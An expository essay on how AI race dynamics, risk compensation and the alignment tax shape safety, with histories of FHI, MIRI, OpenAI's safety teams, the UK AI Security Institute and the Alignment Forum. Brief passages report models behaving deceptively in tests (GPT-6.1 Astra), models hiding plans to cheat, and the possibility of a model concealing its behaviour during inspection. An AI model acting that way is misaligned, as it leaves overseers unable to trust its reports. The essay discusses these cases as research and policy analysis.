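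A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, differences in skill matter more than anything a team can gain by skimping on safety.

The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the calculation is short. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. But if it was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/n, it now runs an extra risk of disaster of ε, so it loses ε/n. The gain and loss balance when

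s = µ/(en),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and a disaster is as likely as not.

The paper also solves the cases in which each team knows only its own capability and in which everyone knows everyone's. Its formulas give these probabilities of disaster for µ = 1:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
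|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams never makes disaster less likely, and adding teams usually doesn't either. But more teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At µ = 4 and enmity 0.5, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five.

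Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised that ignorance was safest. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a later model and reaches a different conclusion about openness between rivals. It found that public information is less risky than private information unless a small lead in performance almost guarantees victory. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. A government that wants companies to disclose their capabilities would therefore need to know how decisive a small lead is.

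The 2013 paper recommends reducing enmity through trust, shared discoveries and joint projects, and encouraging teams to merge. It also suggests steering research towards kinds of AI in which risk-taking brings little advantage. It doesn't vary the price of safety, but the alignment tax is easy to add. Suppose that a technical advance cuts the price, so that a team's score is c − ts, with t below 1. Dividing every score by t leaves the ranking unchanged, so the teams behave as if capabilities ranged up to µ/t. When nobody knows any capability, the balance becomes

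s = µ/(t × e × n).

With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, halving how much safety slows a team raises s from 0.5 to 1 and removes the risk. Halving the enmity has the same effect, so technical and political work can substitute for each other here, and reducing the slowdown never increases the risk. But the result depends on the prize being the same whatever kind of AI a team builds, which means a team with better safety methods cannot use them to attempt something more ambitious.

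### When developers spend the gain on ambition

In a toy model, risk = ambition × (1 − safety), where ambition, on a scale from 0 to 1, is how far a developer pushes its system's capability and use. With ambition at 0.5 and safety at 0.6, the risk is 0.20. A better technique that raises safety to 0.8 lowers the risk to 0.10. If the developer then doubles its ambition to 1, the risk returns to 0.20, so the developer has a more capable product but the public is no safer than before.

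Economists call this risk compensation. Robert Trager and four co-authors modeled it among competing developers, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presented an interactive version in 2022. The announcement describes a hypothetical breakthrough that lets companies align many AI systems with little loss of performance. Everyone learns how to use it, yet several years later the deployed systems are as risky as before. Each company could have kept its old performance and been safer, but it accepted more risk to outcompete its rivals.

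The offset stops when developers reach a performance boundary, beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. In the toy example the boundary is 1. A developer already there can't respond to a safety improvement by becoming more ambitious, so raising safety from 0.8 to 0.9 permanently cuts the risk from 0.20 to 0.10. Modeling Cooperation concludes that small safety improvements are most reliable when companies are reckless, because reckless companies may already operate at the boundary. Companies that care somewhat about safety have been limiting performance, and a small improvement may lead them to limit it less.

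In this model, when safety becomes cheaper, some or all of the benefit is usually lost, but the risk does not usually increase. Risk can increase only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the rule for deciding the winner takes a particular mathematical form. Modeling Cooperation considers that highly unlikely in practice.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) applies similar reasoning to two states racing to deploy a risky technology. Each can wait until it understands the technology better, use a safer but weaker version, or use a stronger version that is more likely to cause a disaster for both. Safety research may bring forward the use of a dangerous version that both states had avoided. Greater enmity never reduces the risk of disaster, but it makes safety research more likely to help. Bitter rivals already use the dangerous version, so making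 it safer leads to little extra recklessness.

The behaviour of the state that is behind also matters. If it is far behind, or only moderately hostile, it waits. If it is very hostile and close enough to win by cutting corners on safety, it may do so, and the danger then falls if it catches up. Some experimental evidence fits this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. An idealised game is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a company with lawyers and investors, but the result shows that people can respond to competition as the models assume.

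Risk compensation doesn't require competition. *Notes on risk compensation* (trammell, 2024) models one developer with no rivals. Outsiders first do an amount S of safety work, and the developer then chooses a level of capability C. The developer gets C + k if the system proves safe and 0 if there is a catastrophe, where k is the value the developer places on a world without advanced AI.

One formula that fits the model gives a survival chance of e^(−C/S), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. The developer does best with C = S − k, or with no AI at all if S is below k. If k is 1, one unit of safety work leads the developer to build nothing, and survival is certain. With two units it chooses C = 1 and survival falls to 61 per cent, and with four it chooses C = 3 and survival falls to 47 per cent. Survival falls because safety work makes the developer willing to take a risk it would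 otherwise refuse. If k were 0, survival would stay at 37 per cent however much safety work outsiders did.

Aviation shows why making a technology safer can increase the total number of accidents, and why this effect eventually stops. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once planes were safe enough for mass travel, further safety work greatly reduced crashes per flight, because airlines gain little by flying recklessly. The evidence that people respond to safety improvements by taking more risks is especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock car racing series, where driving slightly faster can win a race.

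Whether AI is more like aviation or motor racing depends on how much developers still gain from extra capability. trammell doesn't claim to know how large the effect is in AI, but suggests RLHF as a possible example, because it may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models by making them more reliable. *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a similar "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but as alignment improves, the system becomes useful and developers have a huge incentive to deploy it before it is trustworthy.

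### What a common rule would change

In the toy example, if a regulator capped ambition at 0.5, the better technique would halve the risk, as its inventors had hoped. But some policies that seem to favour safety can backfire, and predicting which ones takes technical knowledge.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies the price of computing power. In its model, developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Performance is p = BX^β, where X is the compute used for performance. The odds of avoiding a disaster are s = AY^α p^(−θ), where Y is the compute used for safety. A and B are constants, and α and β describe how effectively compute increases safety and performance, respectively. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, so a large θ means a large alignment tax.

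Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that cheaper chips lead a developer to double both kinds of spending. The odds of avoiding disaster rise by 19 per cent if θ is 0.5 but fall by 16 per cent if θ is 1.5. More generally, among identical developers, more expensive compute makes disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. An official who wants to tax chips to improve safety therefore needs an estimate of θ, which has to come from people who know how AI systems behave as they grow.

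The effect of a subsidy depends just as much on its size and on who receives it. A government can make disaster very unlikely by giving one developer compute so cheap that nobody else can compete, because the winner can then concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can make disaster more likely. Subsidising a developer that is somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals often reduces overall safety, though the same subsidy for a much more concerned developer usually improves it.

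*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares paying for more safety research with slowing down. It models three companies that divide their compute between customers, capability research and safety research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three stand to gain, but each company counts only its own share of the loss, and arriving earlier improves its chance of winning the market. If the companies race, they go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1 per cent.

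Requiring every company to devote 25 per cent of its compute to safety, up from 5 per cent, lowers the chance only to 53.6 per cent if they keep racing. In Gan's calibration, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute devoted to safety. Five times the safety compute therefore produces only about 1.6 times as much learning a month, whereas a slower pace gives researchers many more months. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that applies to every company, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

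For the same reason, Gan doubts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence will slow the race. Six leading AI and chip companies signed it in September 2026 and committed to safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model each company gains as much as before from going faster. The audits could still improve safety.

The model assumes that companies will race this fast, so it isn't evidence that they will. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgements taken from the AI Futures Project, as informal as Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk, and Gan set the strength of competition so that racing companies would choose the assumed pace. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, no strength of competition produces that pace. The model is useful for comparing policies, but that comparison also depends on the assumed returns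 to safety research.

Gan's model also gives technical work a large role under the common rule. Delay reduces the danger because researchers learn about safety in the meantime, and what they learn protects every later system. If they learned nothing, delay would mostly prolong exposure to dangerous systems. In this model, a treaty or law that slows AI down therefore achieves little without safety research, and safety research achieves much less when companies keep racing.

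### Casper's case for a lasting institutional problem

In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), computer scientist Stephen Casper argues that the AI safety community gives technical alignment too much weight. He thinks alignment is enough for safety only if the combined effects of many systems cause no catastrophe and the people in control are reliably benevolent and responsible. He expects powerful AI to spread beyond one small group, which would make it almost inevitable that some of the people who control it are malicious or reckless.

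He compares AI with nuclear technology, where engineers have almost solved the "alignment" problem. Reactors reliably produce energy and bombs reliably destroy cities when their users want them to. The remaining danger is nuclear war, which persists for institutional reasons. He doubts that a catastrophe would come from people following the best safety practices of their time. He also suspects that companies emphasise alignment partly because solving it would bring them money and power. His priorities are more capable governments, more transparency and accountability, and better preparation for disasters.

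A technical alignment researcher replied that Casper should have written two posts, one arguing that technical alignment is easy, so research on deception or oversight is a waste of time, and another arguing that governance, institutions and competition are on a bad course. The researcher disagreed with the first claim, agreed with the second, and thought it misleading to combine them.

The reply compared alignment with biosafety. Some laboratories study dangerous viruses under inadequate precautions, but that doesn't make inventing BSL-4, the strictest level of containment, a waste of time. One group should make BSL-4 cheap and easy to use, another should press laboratories to use it, and a third should argue against the most dangerous research. The alignment tax calls for the same division of work, with technical and political efforts going on in parallel.

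Casper answered that he was glad such containment existed and didn't oppose alignment solutions. He meant that the leading companies and their allies gave alignment more attention than its usefulness deserved, and that progress on it also sped up the development of powerful AI and worsened misuse. But in the same exchange he said that people were more likely than not already good enough at alignment. So he holds both claims, and they need separate evidence.

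The nuclear comparison is good evidence that solving alignment wouldn't be enough. It is weak evidence about whether present alignment methods are good enough, because a reactor doesn't hide its behaviour during an inspection, as an AI model might. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after the model behaved deceptively in tests counts against Casper's optimism, though it concerns one model and the company caught the problem before release. Even if he is right that disasters come when people ignore the best practices, somebody has to develop those practices first, and people are less likely to ignore ones that are easy to adopt.

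The two also disagreed about whom Casper was criticising. The researcher said practically every alignment researcher he could think of talked about governance and races. Casper preferred to judge people by what they worked on, and thought most of those studying oversight, interpretability or deception acted as if the technical problem were the whole problem. But choosing a technical job isn't good evidence that someone believes this. Another participant worked on technical safety because it suited his skills, but he largely shared Casper's view of the problem and gave almost all his donations to AI governance.

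Another critic rejected the word "neverending". He expected a decisive period of a few decades at most, after which systems much more capable than people would solve most of today's coordination problems. Casper replied that he didn't expect human institutions to lose control to a small regime. The critic had meant something more like the way the internet and widespread democracy forced governments to work differently. His prediction leaves Casper's priorities mostly unchanged for now, because a few decades is still a long time to keep competing companies in check, and more capable systems will improve human institutions only if they are aligned when people start to rely on them.

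## What happened in organisations that combined or separated the two?

Four organisations have arranged technical and governance work in different ways. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford put macrostrategy, technical safety and governance researchers in the same offices. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave up most of its alignment research to work on policy and public communication. OpenAI created separate teams for alignment and for preparing the world for advanced AI, then dissolved several of them. The UK's AI Security Institute does technical research inside a government department. In each case funding, leadership or the public mood changed along with the structure, so it is hard to say what the structure caused.

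### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 as a three-year project on humanity's long-term prospects. It lasted 19 years as a research centre in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) tells its history as an insider and warns that his account is biased and incomplete.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) worked on technical safety before governance. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. AI practitioners doubted that AI safety was real science, so FHI's members began publishing at AI conferences. FHI later concluded that even a technical solution might not be enough, because getting people to develop and deploy safe AI was a separate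 set of problems. Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up a governance programme, which became FHI's largest team.

At its peak, just before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff. They could form their own subgroups with wide autonomy, and they held many research discussions but few planning meetings. The groups mixed, and a photograph from January 2018 shows Ben Garfinkel, of the governance programme, discussing AI safety with Jan Leike, a technical researcher.

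Some of the work drew on both fields. Armstrong, one of the two technical hires, was first author on *Racing to the Precipice*, the model of competing AI teams. Dafoe worked with Owain Evans, who studied how machines could learn human values, on a much-cited survey asking AI researchers when they expected machines to outperform people. Leike and Dafoe co-wrote a 2021 paper with others on requiring AI researchers to describe the broader impacts of their work. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that advanced AI might arrive as a collection of services instead of a single agent with goals of its own. He based this partly on technical arguments and partly on what engineers and companies tend to build.

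These examples show that researchers at FHI worked across alignment and governance, but people in different cities can also write joint papers. The institute's 2018 report on malicious uses of AI had authors from several organisations. FHI's farewell statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* (2024), lists AI alignment and AI governance among the ideas the institute helped to start. Sandberg is more careful about the credit, saying that FHI was often not the only early actor and that outside associates did most of the field-building on many topics. He thinks the institute mattered partly because it gave people in new fields a stable place to visit and talk.

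Sharing an office was not enough to produce people who could work across disciplines. FHI had plenty of applicants, but its staff often found them too narrowly focused and not interested enough in connecting their research to other people's. In 2018 it started a two-year programme to train young researchers across a wider range of the institute's subjects.

### How the governance team left Oxford

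In 2021 the governance team became an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sandberg says it left to escape the Philosophy Faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. GovAI said at the time that its director, Dafoe, had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The university would not let him hold both posts, which GovAI needed him to do to remain an Oxford research centre. The team had already considered becoming a nonprofit, which would mean much less administration. Most of its members also worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

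The two accounts are compatible, since the faculty's rules could have made leaving attractive before Dafoe's new job made it necessary. Neither account says that the governance researchers had stopped learning from their technical colleagues or that the two groups hindered each other. After the move, GovAI kept its core research largely the same and expanded its field-building, which its new structure made easier. It lists publications at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, as well as in *International Organization*, a journal of international politics, so it did not become a purely political institute.

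But leaving the university created a different problem, a potential conflict of interest. Dafoe was to remain co-leader of GovAI while working for DeepMind, and GovAI's research agenda included the questions of when states should take control of AI companies and what legal tools they could use. When a reader of the announcement asked how a DeepMind employee's leadership would affect that research, GovAI replied that it would continue to study regulation. It planned a board without a majority from industry, policy or academia, and people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the relevant decision. It later published a conflict-of-interest policy and said that it did not accept money from private companies.

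A governance group gains technical knowledge if its director works inside an AI laboratory, but outsiders then have more reason to question its advice about that laboratory. Recusal works best for individual decisions, such as whether to publish a ranking of how responsible companies are. It does less to keep the director's ties from influencing which questions the group studies, because recusal applies only to projects that someone has proposed.

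### Why the institute closed

FHI ran into trouble despite being well funded. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, gave it £13.3 million in 2018, the largest donation in the faculty's history at the time. Much of this remained unspent because the faculty had limited capacity to process new appointments and later froze hiring. Staff joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", the 308 emails they had to read and write to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

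In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from raising funds or hiring. Its lead researchers and most promising juniors gradually left, and in late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In a statement that appears in *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* (2024), Oxford called the closure a difficult decision and thanked the institute for an important contribution. Sandberg's explanation therefore comes from only one party to the dispute, though he also blames FHI for investing too little in university politics, misjudging several times how other parts of the university would take its messages, and keeping its informal structure after growing too large for it.

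In his final report on FHI, Sandberg says that a team from varied backgrounds was valuable and that such work requires curiosity about what other disciplines do and why. This applied to administrators too, and most of the very successful ones joined the discussions and helped write papers. But it was difficult to hire such a team inside a philosophy faculty. FHI found it nearly impossible to make a senior appointment in a subject that belonged to another faculty, and could not hire people without a conventional academic background.

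Shared offices were only part of the reason for FHI's results. FHI also gave people short contracts and extended perhaps 30 per cent of them, so those who stayed had passed an unusually strict selection. One member quoted in the report thinks that the right people and intellectual culture mattered most, and that an administrator who copied the organisational structure would not get comparable results.

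FHI's closure doesn't rule out housing this kind of work at a university. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) now runs a doctoral programme in technical AI governance and announced an intake of seven students in an autumn newsletter. FHI spent its last years sharing a building with several nonprofits. The building's planners had designed the lunch room so that people from different organisations would talk to one another. Such an arrangement provides some of the conversation without making everyone depend on the same faculty for contracts.

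### MIRI's change of purpose

MIRI reorganised because its leaders changed their minds about alignment, and it had changed direction before. According to MIRI (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. It concentrated on the mathematical theory of agents from 2013 and on a more engineering-heavy programme from 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that this programme had "largely failed".

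MIRI withdrew from alignment research in stages. It began to scale back the research in late 2020 and 2021, and began moving to communications and governance in 2023, according to its end-of-year update (MIRI, 2024). It announced the new strategy in January 2024, three months after Malo Bourgon became chief executive.

The decision rested on two judgements. The technical one was that alignment research would not succeed in time. In autumn 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers, whose median forecast was nine years until AGI. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of them more than they expected, which suggested that dangerous systems might need few further advances in algorithms. MIRI also thought most alignment researchers were working on side issues or assuming the central difficulties away.

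The other judgement was political. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide halt was the most-read page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and Bourgon attended a US Senate forum where the majority leader began by asking everyone for their probability of doom. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) summarises the result as growing pessimism about solving alignment in time and growing hope, "relatively speaking", for an agreement between governments to halt frontier AI for a very long time. MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to save anyone, but it thought every other plan it knew of was worse.

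MIRI's case is direct evidence that a governance conclusion can depend on a view of alignment. A commenter worried that the new message would collapse if alignment research made visible progress. Someone replying on MIRI's side wrote that they would be much less enthusiastic about government intervention without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time. The case doesn't show that the premise is true. Another commenter thought that only 10 to 20 people had ever attempted original approaches to the problem, and that many of them shared similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence about what others might achieve. The commenter compared them to the physicists who searched for the ether for decades because they took absolute rest for granted.

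Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, dissented in a footnote to the announcement. She agreed that communication and policy work could help in the short term, but thought that in the longer term MIRI was better placed to do research. She wanted technical work to support regulation, such as work on safety standards and the measurements they would need. She also expected persuading government science advisers and the people who run AI laboratories to achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

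The change was slow and expensive. One reader of MIRI's announcement had asked whether people recruited for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment could do policy work that needed quite different skills. MIRI dealt with this largely by hiring. It spent much of 2024 recruiting and training new teams and moving to a larger office. One reader complained that its end-of-year update contained barely any details of completed work.

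By the end of 2025, MIRI had a communications team of about seven full-time staff, including Soares and Yudkowsky, and a separate governance team (MIRI, 2025). It still supported a small amount of alignment research. Its median budget for 2026 was about $8 million, of which it expected to spend $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, a category that now included most of the governance work. Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had become a bestseller, and some members of Congress had told MIRI that the book influenced their thinking. MIRI said it was too early to assess the book's effect with confidence.

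### Technical work for a halt

MIRI's Technical Governance Team studies how governments could stop the development of superintelligence and check that others had stopped too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares four scenarios, including a light-touch world much like the present one and one in which countries sabotage each other's AI development to slow it. The team concluded that only its "Off Switch and Halt" scenario avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Later that year, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, set out a draft agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some kinds of research, but let people keep using today's safe applications.

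A country could break such an agreement by secretly training a large model, and much of the team's work is about preventing this. One idea is to limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to continually exchange huge amounts of data, whereas separate groups can answer users' questions with much less traffic between them. Slow connections could therefore allow a data centre to serve existing models but make training a new one impractical.

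The MIRI Technical Governance Team's blog lists a project on these limits from July 2026. Other posts from that year cover illicit training spread across many sites, and hidden channels that could leak information from a data centre that inspectors don't trust. A project published in August examined how limits on training are affected when developers use more computing power to run a finished model. If a model can become much more capable by computing for longer before it answers, a rule that counts only training will miss some of the danger.

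MIRI chose these problems because of its pessimism about alignment, but others can check the answers without sharing it. An engineer who expects alignment to be easy can still test whether slow connections prevent training, and a government that wants a much milder agreement could use the same technique. For most of this work, the team needs people who understand chips, networks and diplomacy, not MIRI's alignment researchers.

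MIRI worked mostly on policy and communication in 2026. Its June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), introduced a news service that publishes seven days a week and reported that the governance team had six papers at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. MIRI also published memos for policymakers, including one, updated in October, on China's statements about governing AI. MIRI now says on its website that its alignment efforts over two decades "failed to prevent the current emergency".

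In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee gave a more mixed review of its past projects, calling the early mathematical research and the book clear successes but saying that the research push of 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing. MIRI had kept research private by default for fear of speeding up AI, so outsiders can't easily tell whether that push failed because alignment is hard or because the approach was poor. MIRI's leaders had good reason to stop a programme they no longer believed in, but other alignment groups use different methods and can't infer from this that they should stop too.

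### OpenAI's dissolved teams

OpenAI has repeatedly created teams with a broad safety mission and later divided their work among other teams. These changes didn't follow a public change of view about whether alignment was possible.

| Team | Announced | Task | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | Find ways to align systems much more capable than people | Dissolved in May 2024 |
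| Preparedness | October 2023 | Measure dangerous capabilities and plan safeguards | Its framework remains in use, in revised form |
| AGI Readiness | By 2024, from earlier policy research | Advise on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI | Disbanded in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | Promote the company's mission, inside and outside it | Disbanded in February 2026 |

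Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led the Superalignment team with Leike, the former FHI researcher. The company gave them four years to solve the problem and promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. In December of that year the team published an experiment testing whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. They used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to label training examples for GPT-4. On language tasks, the resulting GPT-4 usually performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor but below what it could do with correct labels. Other researchers can assess this alignment work without knowing anything about the company's politics.

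OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI described the dissolution as a way to integrate the team's work more deeply into its other research.

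Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, gave different reasons for leaving in October 2024. He wanted to publish more freely, be more independent, and work on problems that affected the whole industry. In his farewell essay, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. OpenAI said that it supported his decision and that he could have a wider impact outside the company. It moved the team's economists to the chief economist's group and the remaining members to other teams.

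OpenAI described the end of its Mission Alignment team as routine reorganisation. The team's leader, Josh Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist", and the rest of the small team moved elsewhere in the company.

Brundage's complaint is stronger evidence for separating some governance research from companies than Leike's is for separating alignment. A policy researcher can study the industry from outside and may be freer to criticise it there. An alignment researcher who leaves loses access to the most capable models and the chips to run them, unless another company provides both. (Leike joined Anthropic within weeks.)

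Alignment research continued at OpenAI despite the dissolutions. Baker and colleagues' experiment on models that hide their plans to cheat came out in 2025, after the Superalignment team had gone. The departures also don't show that a separate team was a bad idea. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, Altman had returned within days, and the resulting conflict could have ended the team under any structure.

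OpenAI's response to the incidents of summer 2026, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, concentrated on who can stop a training run. Its September guidelines let the head of safety veto one. This addresses a problem the Superalignment arrangement left open, which is that a team with excellent researchers and a large budget on paper may still be unable to stop a project whose leaders ignore its findings.

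### Technical research inside a government

In November 2023 the British government turned its taskforce on frontier AI into the AI Safety Institute, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the tasks of evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and sharing information with policymakers, companies and others. The institute would provide evidence to help ministers decide what to do. It would not regulate AI or certify any system as safe.

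Because the institute is part of the department, its findings can reach those ministers quickly. Its researchers are civil servants, so they can brief officials before a result is public, or when it is too sensitive to publish. If they found a reliable way to make a new model explain how to produce a nerve agent, they could tell the developer and the government at once, without waiting for a journal or publishing instructions that others could copy. They also publish reports for readers who do not receive these briefings. The institute's tests before a model's release have depended largely on companies' voluntary cooperation, so learning about a danger this way does not give the government any power to delay the model.

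The same closeness lets ministers change what the researchers work on. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and much of its existing research already concerned such dangers. Still, he was deciding what the institute should cover, and researchers disagree about what AI safety includes. By Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition, research on harm from biased systems is as much a part of AI safety as research on weapons.

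The institute's remit still included alignment. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had helped to invent debate, a method in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. In 2025 he and three colleagues sketched a safety case based on debate for an AI agent doing research inside an AI company. Their argument depends on four claims: the agent has become good at debate; being good at debate means that it is mostly honest; it will not become much less honest in use; and the setting where the company uses it can tolerate some errors. The first three are problems for alignment researchers, but the fourth also needs someone with authority over the deployment to decide how many errors, and of what kind, are acceptable. Nobody yet has good evidence for all four claims, so Irving and his colleagues also listed research problems to work on.

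The institute pays outsiders to work on such problems too. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund that offered grants of up to £1 million and access to computing power. Its partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when the total reached £27 million and the first 60 projects received support. The fund lets a government encourage alignment research without employing all the researchers, and a mathematician with a grant doesn't have to work on policy. But the institute also tests models made by Anthropic and OpenAI, which help pay for the fund, so it has to keep its judgements of those models separate from its fundraising.

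The institute's access to ministers is easier to show than its influence on their decisions. Outsiders can read a published evaluation to see what a model did in a test, but they usually can't see the advice a minister receives. To attribute a decision to the institute's research, they would need to know what the minister had planned to do before reading that research.

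## What does sharing forums and journals do to the quality of research?

Alignment and governance researchers can share a website, conference or journal even if they work in different cities. A shared venue improves research if readers from one field catch mistakes that the author's own colleagues would miss. For example, someone drafting a law that relies on tests for deception could hear from an engineer who has seen such tests fail. Sharing a venue does harm if the people judging the work can't tell whether it is right or tend to make the same mistakes as its author.

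### How the Alignment Forum works

The team behind LessWrong, a broader discussion site about reasoning and AI, launched the AI Alignment Forum in October 2018. According to an entry on the EA Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, the founders might have invested in a journal or a conference two decades earlier, but they thought a website could offer "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review".

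The AI Alignment Forum has included some strategy as well as technical work. By August 2021, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments to it. According to its *Welcome & FAQ!*, from the same month, discussion ranged from technical models of agency to "the strategic landscape". Of the three popular posts listed there, *Embedded Agents* is about the theory of agents and *Are we in an AI overhang?* is about how suddenly AI might advance.

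In 2021 the Forum had between 50 and 100 members, who worked at organisations such as MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute or collaborated with people there. Members can post without review and can promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. The administrators usually offer membership only after several existing members are excited by someone's work; working on alignment professionally is not enough.

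Suppose a policy analyst who isn't a member of the Forum writes about how inspectors could count AI chips. She can post it on LessWrong, where anyone can comment, and hope that a Forum member promotes it. She can also submit it directly to the Forum, whose administrators promise a decision within three days and at least one sentence of explanation if they reject it. The post is public on LessWrong while she waits, and the administrators can take the reaction there into account. They will probably accept it if several Forum members are already discussing it.

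This review determines who sees a post on the Forum, but three days is rarely enough to check a difficult argument. The founders intended readers to do that checking afterwards, through votes and comments. Every Forum post also appears on LessWrong, but the two sites keep separate reputation scores, so a reader can distinguish Forum members' opinion of a post from the wider public's.

The Forum therefore selects posts that trusted members want to read, rather than separating technical work from governance by rule, and it accepts that this will exclude some good posts. Since most of the trusted members are alignment researchers, the analyst's post will appear there only if one of them, or an administrator, finds chip inspections interesting. A good post is more likely to be missed if few members know its subject.

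### What the first users wanted to read

While the Forum was in open testing, its administrators asked 34 early users to imagine seeing one post a day and to score how often each type of content should appear. A score of 2 meant once every three or four months, 4 meant once every week or two, and 5 meant a third of all posts.

| Type of content | Average score |
|---|---|
| New theoretical alignment research | 4.4 |
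| New alignment research using machine learning | 4.2 |
| Informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions | 4.1 |
| Clearer explanations or summaries of earlier alignment research | 3.7 |
| Formal discussion with an uncertain connection to alignment | 3.5 |
| Informal discussion of basic questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
| Technical ideas clearly unrelated to alignment | 2.2 |
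| Typical forecasting of general AI, with no special relevance to alignment | 2.2 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is larger than it looks, because a 4 on this scale means wanting to see something about ten times as often as a 2. The users wanted to see new theory more often than once every week or two, but were content to see general forecasting only three or four times a year.

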